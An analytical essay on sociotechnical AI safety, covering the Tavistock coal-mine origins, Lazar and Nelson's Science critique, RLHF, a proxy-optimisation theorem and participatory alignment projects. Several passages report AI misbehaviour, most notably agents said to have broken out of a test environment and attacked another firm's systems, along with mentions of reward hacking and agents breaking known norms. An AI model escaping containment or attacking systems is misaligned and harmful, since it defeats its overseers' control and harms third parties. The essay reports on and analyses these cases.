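# Sociotechnical AI safety: Lazar and Nelson's critique and the dispute over whether safety researchers practise it

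## What "sociotechnical" means and how it differs from technical AI safety

Sociotechnical AI safety is an approach to preventing harm from artificial intelligence (AI) that treats an AI model and the people, organisations and institutions around it as one system. It is usually contrasted with technical alignment, which is research on making a model reliably pursue the goals, or follow the rules, that its developers intend. The contrast became an open dispute in July 2023, when the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson argued in *Science* ("AI safety on whose terms?") that only a sociotechnical approach can limit the dangers of advanced AI. AI companies, governments and their critics now all use the word "sociotechnical", often without defining it.

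### From coal mines to AI policy

The word "sociotechnical" comes from the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations, a London research body that studied British coal mines after the Second World War. Eric Trist, a founding member of the institute, dates the idea to 1949 in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (1981). The state had just nationalised the coal industry. Productivity lagged behind mechanisation, absenteeism averaged 20 per cent, and men were leaving for factory jobs. Mechanised pits mostly used the "longwall" method, in which a large workforce cut a long coal face, each man doing one task under close supervision.

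Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the institute, went back to his old colliery in South Yorkshire and found small groups working a new seam, the Haighmoor, in a different way. They swapped roles and shifts and largely ran themselves, much as miners had done before the machines came. Absenteeism was low, accidents were rare and output was high. The 1951 paper by Trist and Bamforth that scholars cite as the origin of the concept is instead about the troubled longwall system. The regional coal board had stopped the Haighmoor research and objected to the two men mentioning the seam in print.

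Trist concluded that a mine's output and its miners' satisfaction depend on the fit between equipment and work organisation, so improving either alone can fail. The best test of this was a later Tavistock study in Durham, which compared two longwall faces with the same conditions, equipment and kind of workforce. Self-managing groups of 40 to 50 men worked one face, while the other kept the conventional division of labour. Output was 25 per cent higher in the self-managing groups, and accidents, sickness and absenteeism were half as common. The comparison is narrow and the account comes from Trist, whose theory it supports, but it is a relevant test because it varied the organisation of work while keeping the equipment the same.

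Sociologists of science later gave the word a wider meaning. Wiebe Bijker, for example, traced the survival of some early bicycle designs over others partly to disputes about how women should travel. Chen and Metcalf (2024) apply this tradition to AI in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, an explainer for the research institute Data & Society. They define a sociotechnical perspective as viewing society and technology together as one system, and looking for the causes of success or failure in the middle ground between the two. They also complain that people use the word inconsistently. Some policy documents leave it undefined, some AI teams use it for algorithmic harms in general, and some technologists apply it to social problems they would rather leave to others.

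### Three claims under one word

Part of the muddle is that people use "sociotechnical" to make three different claims.

One is the causal claim that harm arises from interactions between a model and its setting, so nobody can find it by inspecting the model alone. An example is SepsisWatch, a machine-learning program that helps staff at Duke University Hospital spot sepsis. Its designers had thought hard about the authority of physicians. But according to the research that Chen and Metcalf summarise, nurses and technicians did most of the work of handling the program and interpreting its output, and they had to repair the routines it disrupted. The program was effective partly because of this labour, which the designers had not planned for and which a test of the model's predictions would not have revealed.

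People who think the causes lie partly in workplaces and institutions often conclude that safety research needs people who know how to study such places. Bamforth, for example, learned about the Haighmoor by visiting it. Chen and Metcalf insist that the sociotechnical approach is above all an empirical method, and that "sociotechnical" is not a synonym for "ethical" or "good".

The claim about authority is that the people a system affects should help decide what counts as safe. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) gives the most careful argument for it. The paper distinguishes normative uncertainty, where a standard of good behaviour exists but the system has not yet learned it, from normative indeterminacy, where no agreed standard exists. More data can resolve uncertainty but not indeterminacy. For example, no dataset can settle how many innocent claimants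 it is acceptable for a welfare-fraud detector to flag for each fraudster it catches, because people have not agreed on a number, so someone has to choose one. That alone does not show that the affected people should choose, so the paper adds a premise from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, that democracies find out through dissent that a rule is faulty, which is information designers lose if they cannot hear objections.

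In practice, an organisation can accept one of the three claims without accepting the others, as happened in the mines. The National Coal Board did not dispute the Durham results, yet it declined to promote self-managing groups; its regional board had earlier feared that such groups would take power from managers. An AI company could likewise employ ethnographers to watch how hospitals use its model and still keep every decision about acceptable risk to itself. Evidence for the causal claim therefore gives little support to the claim about authority.

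### Reliable components and safe systems

Engineers have their own version of the causal claim. In the discipline of system safety, they find, assess and control hazards across a whole system, including its operators, managers and the rules they work under. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025), a response to that year's International AI Safety Report, applies the work of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, to AI. The central distinction is between reliability and safety. A component is reliable if it dependably does what its specification requires, which engineers can measure by testing the component alone. Safety depends on how all the parts behave together in a particular environment, so engineers cannot determine it by examining any one part.

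A facial recognition model can work exactly as specified and still cause harm. Suppose that it matches faces to names with almost no errors, and that an official uses it to pick out members of a persecuted minority in a crowd. A more accurate model would make matters worse, because each correct match adds to the harm. The remedies are limits on who may use the model and for what, rather than changes to the model itself.

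Dobbe also makes the converse point that a system can be safe even when one of its components is unreliable. AI weather forecasts in aviation are sometimes wrong, but pilots train for sudden changes and receive live measurements, so a wrong forecast seldom becomes a hazard.

One established procedure for analysing an AI system in this way is System Theoretic Process Analysis, which Shalaleh Rismani presented at a Stanford workshop that Lazar co-organised in November 2023. According to *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024), the analyst starts with the losses to avoid, such as a patient's death from a missed diagnosis, and maps who or what controls each part of the process. The analyst then lists the control actions that would be unsafe, such as a nurse silencing an alert, and works out scenarios in which they would occur. Participants noted that the procedure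 assumes the analyst has some control over the system and already knows which losses matter. Both assumptions are doubtful for a chatbot that will answer questions on almost anything.

If "safety" can only describe whole systems, then no model is safe in isolation, but it does not follow that most of the danger comes from outside the model. How much of the danger comes from the model is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a sepsis alert and an AI agent that deceives its operators. System safety also includes work on components. Leveson's account, which Dobbe and colleagues quote, describes safety as enforcing constraints on how components behave as well as on how they interact.

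### Technical alignment and the choices inside it

Technical alignment is largely work on one component, the model. *Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) divides it into two parts. Forward alignment trains a model to behave well, either by using feedback or by preparing it for conditions unlike those in training. Backward alignment checks the result, for example through safety tests, deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour ("red teaming") and interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings.

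The best-known training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it has three steps:

1. Researchers show people different outputs from a model and record which ones they prefer.
2. They use these judgements to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts how far people would approve of any new output.
3. They adjust the original model by reinforcement learning, so that its outputs earn higher scores from the reward model.

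In the third step, the reward model replaces the raters, so the original model learns to maximise a score that reflects whatever they valued, overlooked or misjudged. Dobbe accepts that such methods can make a model more reliable but denies that they can establish safety on their own.

Someone has to settle several social questions before the first step of RLHF can begin, including who the raters are and which outputs they see, even though the method looks like pure engineering. Asking raters which of two answers about a drug overdose is more helpful may produce the opposite ranking from asking which is less harmful. Nathan Lambert, an RLHF researcher, told the Stanford workshop that the method also assumes people's preferences are stable over time and independent of context, and that different people's preferences can sensibly be added up.

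A theorem from technical safety research shows why it matters whom the score leaves out. Suppose a person cares about several independent things and an optimiser's score covers only some of them. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved that, under mild assumptions, continually raising the score eventually leaves the person arbitrarily badly off, because the optimiser sacrifices what the score omits to raise what it includes. At the workshop, Hadfield-Menell applied the result to groups by letting each thing be what one person cares about. Anyone the score ignores then ends up worse off than before, rather than merely missing the benefits. The audience objected that real interests are seldom independent, and the conclusion may fail where they rise and fall together. The theorem supports counting everyone's interests, but it does not show that everyone should have a say.

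Two projects at the workshop tried changing who is asked. In STELA, Google DeepMind researchers held focus groups with members of four groups marginalised in the United States and turned the discussions into rules for a model. These differed in important ways from the rules developers had written. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used Constitutional AI, a relative of RLHF in which a language model ranks outputs according to a written list of principles. They asked a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on them, then trained one model on the public's list and another on the company's. The lists differed significantly. The models performed equally well, and the one trained on the public's list showed slightly less social bias on a standard test.

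The choice of participants clearly changed the rules. Its measured effect on the model was small, but a bias test captures little of what the public might have wanted to change. Neither project gave participants much authority, since the companies ran the exercises and researchers still turned STELA's discussions into rules. Keeping only principles with wide support may also favour majorities, an objection Valenzuela and Harding record from participants.

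### Two research communities

Most technical alignment work comes from a community that calls its field AI safety. Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, described it at the workshop as an "epistemic culture", meaning a community with its own vocabulary, core texts and ways of establishing knowledge. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to longtermism, the view that the far future matters greatly to what people should do now. Ahmed identified four activities that sustain it:

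- Online forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, together with careers advice from organisations such as 80,000 Hours, bring people in and record what the community knows.
- Forecasts of AI progress give newcomers a reason to join, particularly when progress outruns the forecasts.
- Research, which Ahmed considered the most important of the four, comes mainly from AI companies and from non-profits with effective altruist funding.
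- Prize competitions attract outside researchers to the community's problems, though they matter least.

The Alignment Forum limits contributions to people its moderators judge to be experts, so it works rather like a journal. This spreads ideas fast, but it may also keep out people who do not share the members' background. Ahmed's account explains how beliefs about AI risk circulate and gain influence, not whether they are true.

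The other community works on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics, or FATE. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace its roots to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. They suggest that where safety researchers tend to diagnose a badly specified objective, FATE researchers tend to see a system that reproduces an old injustice, and ask whose objective it was. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found a similar split across 3,550 papers. The ethics papers focused on injustice and tangible harms, and the safety papers on anticipating risks from capabilities that AI systems may develop. Researchers in both fields were concerned about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

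Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and report that 83 per cent of co-authorship links stay within one of the two communities. However, they also classify 51 per cent of authors who have at least two papers as "mixed". Roytburg and Miller sorted papers by keywords, and a single paper with terms from both lists is enough to make its author mixed, so this share may overstate the amount of real exchange. Even so, it suggests that the two communities are not completely separate.

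Participants at the Stanford workshop cautioned that neither community is uniform. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with 17 AI safety experts, supports this for the safety community. Many of the experts named a takeover by misaligned AI as the main threat, but the interviewer met more opposition to such standard views than expected. The boundary of the field is also disputed. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple definition on which a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, which would include much FATE research. They argue that this definition, though appealing, conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their field.

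## Lazar and Nelson's argument, premise by premise

Lazar and Nelson (2023) published *AI safety on whose terms?*, a one-page article in *Science*, on 14 July 2023. Large language models had spread quickly, and many people were looking to AI safety for answers. According to the abstract, the major AI companies were purportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting their "trust and safety" teams, which deal with harms from systems already in use. Britain had just put £100 million into a Foundation Model Taskforce and was planning an AI safety summit later that year. With research priorities still taking shape, Lazar and Nelson judged the prevailing technical agenda "inadequate to address critical questions". They concluded that "only a sociotechnical approach can truly limit current and potential dangers of advanced AI."

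The abstract gives this conclusion without the reasoning behind it. A plausible reconstruction of the argument has four steps:

1. Whether AI is safe depends on the system around a model as well as on the model.
2. The prevailing agenda studies mainly the model.
3. What counts as safe is a contested question, which engineers cannot settle alone.
4. A technical agenda is therefore inadequate.

Lazar's lab supports the emphasis on the surrounding system in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, which describes the piece as an argument against "a narrow technical approach" and for seeing AI's risks in the context of the broader systems AI belongs to. The step about contested standards is more conjectural, because it rests on the question in the piece's title and on a summary in Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024), which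 mentions the accountability of AI companies and the values of a "diversity of stakeholders".

### The model and its surroundings

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defended the first step in detail in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil in March 2024. Their main example is phishing. A phishing email may simply tell someone about an urgent deadline and ask them to click on a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. A model could therefore refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write all such emails, including honest ones. Disinformation raises a similar problem, because a propagandist can ask for an accurate summary of the news and add the misleading context afterwards.

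Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly where attackers use a model's output. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. They would keep red teaming, but use it to give early warning of what attackers can now do rather than to certify that a model is safe. They would also have outsiders do the red teaming, since a developer that builds the strongest attack it can may only prove that its own product is dangerous.

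Narayanan and Kapoor's title is broader than their argument, which is mainly about misuse. They say their reasoning applies "less strongly" to accidents and to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. They also allow exceptions within misuse, such as images of child sexual abuse, which a model should refuse to make because they are harmful whatever anyone does with them.

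Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, objects to the blanket claim, arguing that some safety measures make sense at the model level and others at the level of the system or its deployment, and that the choice has to be judged case by case.

In the phishing case, the model cannot judge the request because it lacks information that the user has. A model that tries to escape its operators' control is not missing information in this way, and it may be dangerous in many settings. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls such hazards "upstream" and contrasts them with "downstream" safety, which engineers assess in a particular context of use, such as the road layout, speed limits and weather that a self-driving car will meet.

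In *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*, Millar (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted in July 2026 that its AI agents had broken out of a secure test environment and attacked the computer systems of another AI firm, Hugging Face. The attack depended on both the models and their surroundings, because the agents had to attempt it and the containment had to fail. Better containment might have prevented it, but it would be odd to conclude that the models were not part of the problem. Lazar and Nelson's argument requires only the claim that safety depends partly on the surroundings, which Cullen's objection does not refute.

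### The prevailing agenda

The complaint that safety researchers mainly study the model is about emphasis, and some technical researchers would accept it. Joe Carlsmith, who writes about AI alignment, says in *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) that the non-technical aspects of the problem are "crucially important", and then sets them aside to focus on the technical ones. This is an ordinary division of labour, harmless as long as somebody does the non-technical work.

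In *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (2024), the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that no technical field, including alignment, helps humanity regardless of how people apply its results, although technical researchers would like to find one. Critch published this version of Lazar and Nelson's criticism on the Alignment Forum, the field's own forum, so it is hard to maintain that safety researchers have simply failed to notice the issue.

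A company that employs both alignment researchers and people who deal with harms in use has divided the work between them. The cuts to trust and safety teams matter because a company that keeps only the researchers has abandoned part of that work.

### What an incomplete objective leaves out

The claim that engineers alone cannot settle what counts as safe draws on normative indeterminacy, the problem that people have not agreed on a standard. The theorem about incomplete scores adds a separate point about how much damage an incomplete standard can do.

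*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a state of the world by *L* attributes, and a person's utility, *U*, rises with each of them. A constraint limits which states are possible, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The AI receives a proxy score that depends on only *J* of the *L* attributes, and it raises that score as far as the constraint allows.

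Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the score ends at its lowest possible value. While an attribute is above that value, the AI can trade some of it away for more of what the score rewards. This need not be a disaster, since the lowest value might be tolerable.

The second theorem gives two conditions under which maximising any incomplete score eventually pushes utility below any given level. The first is that, for every level of utility *u*, the states that are both possible and at least as good as *u* form a compact set, which means roughly that moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than *u*. The second is that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the first condition fails, there is at least one incomplete score that the AI can maximise without pushing utility down without limit.

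A small example shows the mechanism. Suppose that true utility is ln *a* + ln *b*, that *a* and *b* must add up to 10, and that the optimiser sees only *a*:

| *a* | *b* | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

Between the last two rows, *a* rises by only 0.09 while utility falls by about 2.3. Each further tenfold cut in *b* lowers utility by about another 2.3, without limit. This happens because of diminishing returns, which make each lost unit of *b* matter more as *b* shrinks. If utility were *a* + *b*, it would be 10 in every row. An optimiser that began with *a* at 1 and *b* at 9 would raise utility from 2.20 to 3.22 before doing any harm, so early results can look encouraging.

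Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they put only the first two in the score because the others are harder to measure. Total utility rises, levels off and then falls. It eventually turns negative whichever two attributes the designers choose.

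In Hadfield-Menell's extension to groups, *a* is what one person cares about and *b* is what another person cares about. The person included in the score then rises from 1.61 to 2.30, while the excluded person falls from 1.61 to −4.61.

Valenzuela and Harding record that the workshop audience doubted the independence assumption. It would fail, for example, if an unpleasant website also lost advertising revenue, because an optimiser that maximises only revenue would then have some reason to protect the site's users. The result also assumes that the score stays fixed while optimisation continues indefinitely. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can do better by updating the score at regular intervals, provided that the AI does not waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for them to react and leaves them able to intervene. Another remedy is to make the AI hold constant every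 attribute that the score omits, though this is difficult without a full list of them.

The theorem gives engineers a strong reason to find out whom their objective omits, but it doesn't establish how to weigh the people they include. Engineers who add ln *a* to ln *b* have already assumed that both people count equally and that one person's gain can make up for another's loss, which are the points in dispute.

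How contested they are depends on the danger. Almost everyone agrees that human extinction would be terrible, so there is little need to ask the public whether to avoid it. People may still disagree about how much risk of extinction is worth accepting for the benefits of advanced AI, and about who is entitled to accept that risk on everyone's behalf.

### "Inadequate" and "only"

If safety depends partly on things outside the model, research confined to the model cannot be enough to ensure it. This part of the argument is sound, and it would hold even if the point about contested standards were wrong. The abstract's last sentence is a stronger claim, because it rules out every approach except one.

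An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a research centre at Columbia University, makes similar claims. Its authors write that model evaluations are "insufficient, on their own" to prevent harm, and that "only" a sociotechnical orientation can give a full understanding of how people, materials and technology produce harm together. The second claim is fairly easy to defend, since a full understanding of a system must cover all its parts. But people can often limit a danger without understanding everything. For example, a model that refuses to produce images of child abuse limits one danger, even though many others remain.

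The argument therefore depends largely on what a sociotechnical approach includes. Opening the Stanford workshop, Lazar said that the best hope lay in integrating "deep technical work" with an equally robust understanding of incentives and power. On that reading, alignment research is part of the sociotechnical approach, and "only" means that neither technical nor social work is enough alone. This is a reasonable position, but it does not justify moving money from technical work to social research, which would require evidence about where the next pound does most good. Even if technical work alone is insufficient, the combined approach could also fail.

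### The dispute over extinction

Lazar had argued about priorities more directly two months before the *Science* piece. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied that other risks from AI were as important and much more urgent. They expected people to do serious harm with AI well before an AI did so by itself, and they warned that the regulations that industry leaders wanted would entrench those leaders' power.

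Lazar and colleagues also argued that if the signatories believed existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company leaders among them should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to national governments. They suspected that most signatories believed runaway AI was "a way off yet" and would require a scientific advance that nobody could foresee. If so, they argued, present harms should come first. They also wanted a public discussion of whether there was "a democratic majority for creating such systems at all".

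A published reply rejected both the ranking and the challenge. It put extinction in a different category because extinction is irreversible, whereas societies can recover from inequality or concentrated power. It also argued that urgency depends on how long a problem takes to solve as well as on when it arrives. On the data centres, it argued that one company stopping alone would only let a less careful competitor take the lead, so the solution had to be international coordination.

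The coordination point explains why a worried executive might carry on, but it answers only part of the challenge. Lazar and colleagues had addressed, as a group, the industry leaders who signed, who included representatives of three of the leading companies. A joint halt by those companies would still have left other developers free to continue. Even so, executives who believed only coordination could work had reason to press for a binding agreement, and signing a one-sentence statement was a small step towards it.

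By the autumn of 2026, "a way off yet" no longer described what prominent people in the field were saying. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, report that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September over the risk of extinction. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "we must slow the pace" of improving AI models. Millar notes that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the call. In Millar's summary, Amodei argued that AI "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems" and that it was already misaligned enough to cause catastrophic damage, though not yet capable enough.

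These warnings undermine the essay's case for putting present harms first, which depended on extreme risks being distant, but they do not prove that it misread the signatories in 2023. The case for asking whether a majority wants such systems does not depend on how distant they are, and is more urgent if they are close. The challenge about the data centres also still partly applies, since Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace rather than a shutdown, and the same issue of the newsletter covers OpenAI's release of a new model, GPT-6 Astra.

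### Thick alignment and the authors' later views

Nelson developed her side of the argument in an October 2023 lecture at Oxford. She drew on the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's distinction between a thin description of what people do and a thick description of what it means to them. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Overview of the Ethics in AI Annual Lecture with Alondra Nelson* describes "thin alignment" as the important and challenging technical work of encoding values in AI. "Thick alignment" analyses AI through description and context, including its uses, the incentives and power around it, and what it means to people. Nelson added that such analysis helps form human values as well as reflect them.

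Nelson applied the idea to chatbots in an Oxford podcast, *Thick Alignment and the Future of AI Governance* (Nelson and Green, 2026). Developers had done at least some safety testing, but people began to use the chatbots as therapists and companions, and some of these uses were linked to self-harm and suicide. Nelson argued that these uses were natural and that a thicker approach would have anticipated them. She proposed a programme like the one that studied the ethical, legal and social implications of the Human Genome Project. She said that when a Chinese researcher later edited human genes, scientists around the world condemned it almost at once because they had discussed the issue for years.

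As Nelson acknowledged, those discussions did not prevent the experiment. The comparison supports her claim that early debate helps societies agree on what is wrong, but it is weaker evidence that thick alignment would prevent harm. Her account of the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, whose drafting she led, illustrates the method better. For most of a year, her team kept two hours free every Tuesday to talk to anyone who asked, including rabbis and high-school students. Officials still wrote the document, so the people they consulted did not share control over it.

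Nelson also blamed public distrust of AI partly on companies that released powerful products while warning that everyone might die. She may be right that this contributed to distrust, but whether developers should stop issuing such warnings depends on whether the warnings are true.

Lazar now takes them seriously. In *Navigating the AGI Reckoning*, a set of slides written after the Hugging Face attack, he says that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of task, "might kill us all", and tells his audience not to downplay this. He thinks governments could prevent it but will probably bungle it. He also calls technical alignment "very interesting" and works on it himself, studying whether AI agents can recognise moral reasons and act on them. He thinks language models already analyse moral problems at least as well as human experts, but that agents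 built on them still break norms they understand.

This is a marked change of emphasis from the May 2023 essay, but the democratic question remains. In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Alex Pascal ask whether democracies should allow the pursuit of AGI at all. Lazar also worries that governments will reduce the dangers of AGI by concentrating authority, and so weaken the liberal institutions they mean to protect.

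Nelson has turned to the visions of the future that guide AI development. In a conversation on 22 October 2026, published as Hendrix and Tucker (2026), *The Edge Dialogues with Dr. Alondra Nelson*, she described a project on "sociotechnical imaginaries", the shared pictures of the future that people attach to a technology. She had spent 18 months reading manifestos by technology investors and AI companies. In one of them, the venture capital firm Founders Fund laments that nobody built the nuclear-powered car that Ford imagined in 1958. This led her to ask who gets to build the future.

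## Do those who use the word work that way?

Within five months of the *Science* article, a Google DeepMind team and a researcher worried about human extinction had both put "sociotechnical" in the titles of their work. This invites the suspicion that AI companies and existential-risk researchers adopted the word as branding and went on testing and changing models as before. Lazar and Nelson do not make that accusation in their abstract, where they call the prevailing technical agenda inadequate. The accusation is about people who say they have moved beyond that agenda.

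Critics have published weaker versions of the charge. De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, argue that AI companies use talk of participation to reinforce their own authority, and that such talk "often masks symbolic—rather than substantive—engagement". But they are discussing the language of collaboration, not the word "sociotechnical". *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) criticises methods more harshly, describing existing AI safety research as largely a mixture of attempts to improve models and "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals", such as audits that look only at the model. It faults the research approach but does not accuse researchers of borrowing the label "sociotechnical".

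The full charge combines a claim about motive with a claim about method, and the two need different evidence. To prove insincerity, a critic would have to show, perhaps from internal messages, that people used the word "sociotechnical" without meaning it. It is easier to show that they do less than the word implies, because much of their work is public, and nearly all the published evidence concerns this second claim. A research team may also fall short because it lacks money, access or influence over its employer, while believing everything it writes.

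An outsider can check four things:

- **Object of study:** do the researchers examine the setting in which people use a model, or only the model?
- **Methods:** could their methods reveal anything about that setting, as interviews, fieldwork and long-term studies of users can?
- **Control:** do affected people have power over the result, or do they only supply opinions?
- **Consequences:** can a bad finding delay, change or stop a release?

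The check on control would be unfair to people who use "sociotechnical" only for the causal claim, since they have not promised to share power. But the check on consequences applies to anyone who claims to be working on safety, since a study protects people only if it leads to some change.

### Google DeepMind's evaluation framework

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, cite Lazar and Nelson among the researchers who had identified a "sociotechnical gap" in AI safety. To close it, the DeepMind team proposed evaluating AI systems at three layers. In the case of misinformation, evaluators would ask:

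1. **Capability:** how often does the system produce false statements?
2. **Human interaction:** do people believe them, given who those people are and how the product labels its output?
3. **Systemic impact:** does widespread use damage trust in shared media, or do fact-checkers and other institutions contain the harm?

On paper, this clearly extends the object of study beyond the model. The team then collected every safety evaluation of generative AI that its members and reviewers knew of by 10 October 2023. Most stayed at the first layer, and evaluations of human interaction and systemic impact were rare. Three quarters of the evaluations tested text, only four tested audio, and none tested video. The count leaves out companies' private evaluations and is now three years old, but it is useful evidence about practice when the word was becoming popular.

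Weidinger and colleagues also give reasons for the imbalance other than insincerity. Automated tests are cheap and easy to repeat, while a long study of people in one hospital or school is slow and hard to generalise. Developers working to tight schedules therefore reuse old tests. For example, a bias test from 2019 inspired one for OpenAI's GPT-3. DeepMind then expanded the prompts for its Gopher model, and Google drew on those prompts to test PaLM 2. None of these steps required anyone to watch a person using the model.

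The weak point of the framework is its division of labour. Weidinger and colleagues give AI developers primary responsibility for testing capabilities and the makers of applications responsibility for human interaction, and they consider governments and other outsiders often best placed to study systemic impact. This is reasonable, since governments can take a longer view and have access to public data. But a developer could endorse all three layers, test only the one it already knew how to test, and leave the rest to others. Outsiders would also depend on the companies for much of the data about how people use their products. The team partly anticipates the problem by noting that the developer and the maker of the application are often the same company.

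The Google researchers want evaluators to be separate from developers, results to reach decision-makers in time, and organisations to be ready to delay, stop or suspend a system. These are recommendations, so they don't show whether Google has ever held back a product because of a study of its users. They do count against the idea that the researchers were engaged in branding, as does the team's public criticism of the narrow tests that AI companies, including its own employer, report when they announce new models. The researchers' sincerity is weaker evidence about the executives who decide on releases.

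### Asking the public

DeepMind's STELA (Sociotechnical Language Agent Alignment) project uses the word in its name. According to Valenzuela and Harding, its focus groups of women, African Americans, Southeast Asian Americans and Latinos met in person to discuss sample model outputs. Experts, such as human rights specialists, reviewed the resulting rules, and participants said the process made them feel empowered.

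The method suits its purpose better than asking isolated crowdworkers to rank answers, because people in a group can explain their reasons and respond to one another. However, *CALMA* (2025), a later study of how to elicit values, points out that researchers selected the dialogues and set the themes in advance. Participants could say how a chatbot should answer on those themes, but researchers did not ask them whether anyone should deploy it.

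At the Stanford workshop, the audience doubted that the process could confer democratic legitimacy, because a leading AI developer had run it. Some wondered whether advocacy groups should have been present, and others questioned the choice of categories, asking, for instance, about the white working class. The DeepMind speakers acknowledged concerns about private companies leading such exercises at all. The objection to company leadership is strong if a company claims public consent for its rules, but it matters less if the company only wants to learn what it has overlooked, because a focus group can reveal that whoever pays for it.

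Anthropic and its partner gave participants more direct influence in Collective Constitutional AI by having members of the public propose the principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) reports that participants contributed 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation, and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then used software to sort participants into two groups by how they had voted, and scored each statement by multiplying the shares of each group that agreed with it.

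If 95 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other agree with a statement, its score is 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38, far below the project's effective cut-off of 0.723. If the first group is twice as large as the second, about 77 per cent of all participants agree with the statement, so it would easily win a simple majority vote. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring method answers this only in part, because it protects a minority only if it is large and distinctive enough for the software to recognise as a group, and smaller minorities can still lose every vote.

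The researchers also made decisions that no vote could overturn. They excluded people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, although it may also affect them. They kept 95 distinct ideas because Anthropic's own list contained 95. The moderators removed the proposal that an AI should report illegal activity, reasoning that changing a model's principles could not give it that ability. Collective Constitutional AI was therefore participatory but also model-centric, since it could consider only requests that retraining a model might satisfy. Someone who wanted chatbots kept out of schools could not have got that into the result.

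About half of the concepts on the two lists overlapped. The public's list put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The reduction in measured bias extended to all nine social dimensions of the test. But across the political spectrum, the public model's answers matched Americans' political opinions slightly less well than the answers of the model trained on Anthropic's list. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the public model declined to take sides more often, which would be consistent with the public's request for impartiality. A model can follow people's wishes without giving answers that match their opinions, so tests of similarity are a poor measure of whether participation worked. The researchers had no direct measure of how far either model followed its principles.

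They acknowledge that they did not seek public input on organisational or governance decisions, and they warn that their project could distract from the need for it. According to the model card for Claude 3, which Anthropic released in 2024, the company added a principle from this research about respect for disability rights to the model's rules. But Anthropic decided which results of the public exercise to use.

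### The wider field

Company projects may be unrepresentative. Dönmez and Falenska (2026) looked at a larger body of work in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, reviewing 281 papers from the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language technology. They started with about 34,000 English abstracts published between 2022 and August 2025 and selected 1,089 using keywords such as "align", "value" and "prefer". They discarded irrelevant topics with the help of software, and three master's students read the remaining 790 titles and abstracts. The students judged that 497 papers were about alignment and that 291 of these had a social aspect. The review excluded ten of the 291 because they involved more than text, which left 281.

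The review found that papers paid more attention to technique than to what counts as good behaviour, or for whom. The largest group, 75 papers, treated alignment as collecting preferences and optimising for them. The students could not identify a clear target in 69 abstracts, more than they assigned to any single goal, including safety. Papers on safety often took their standards from existing datasets without checking whether those standards suited the people who would use the system. Dönmez and Falenska conclude that researchers seldom justify such choices with a theory of values, morals or social norms.

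The reviewers applied the label "sociotechnical" themselves, so their findings are weak evidence about whether people who use the word for their own work practise it. Across the whole archive for those years, words beginning with "sociotech" appeared in no titles and only four abstracts. Most of the 281 papers therefore cannot have used the word in either place. The reviewers also define sociotechnical alignment as making AI behave in socially desirable ways, which focuses on the model from the start. A researcher could meet their standard by naming a theory and a target population, without studying a workplace. The findings do show that alignment research on language models is often vague about society.

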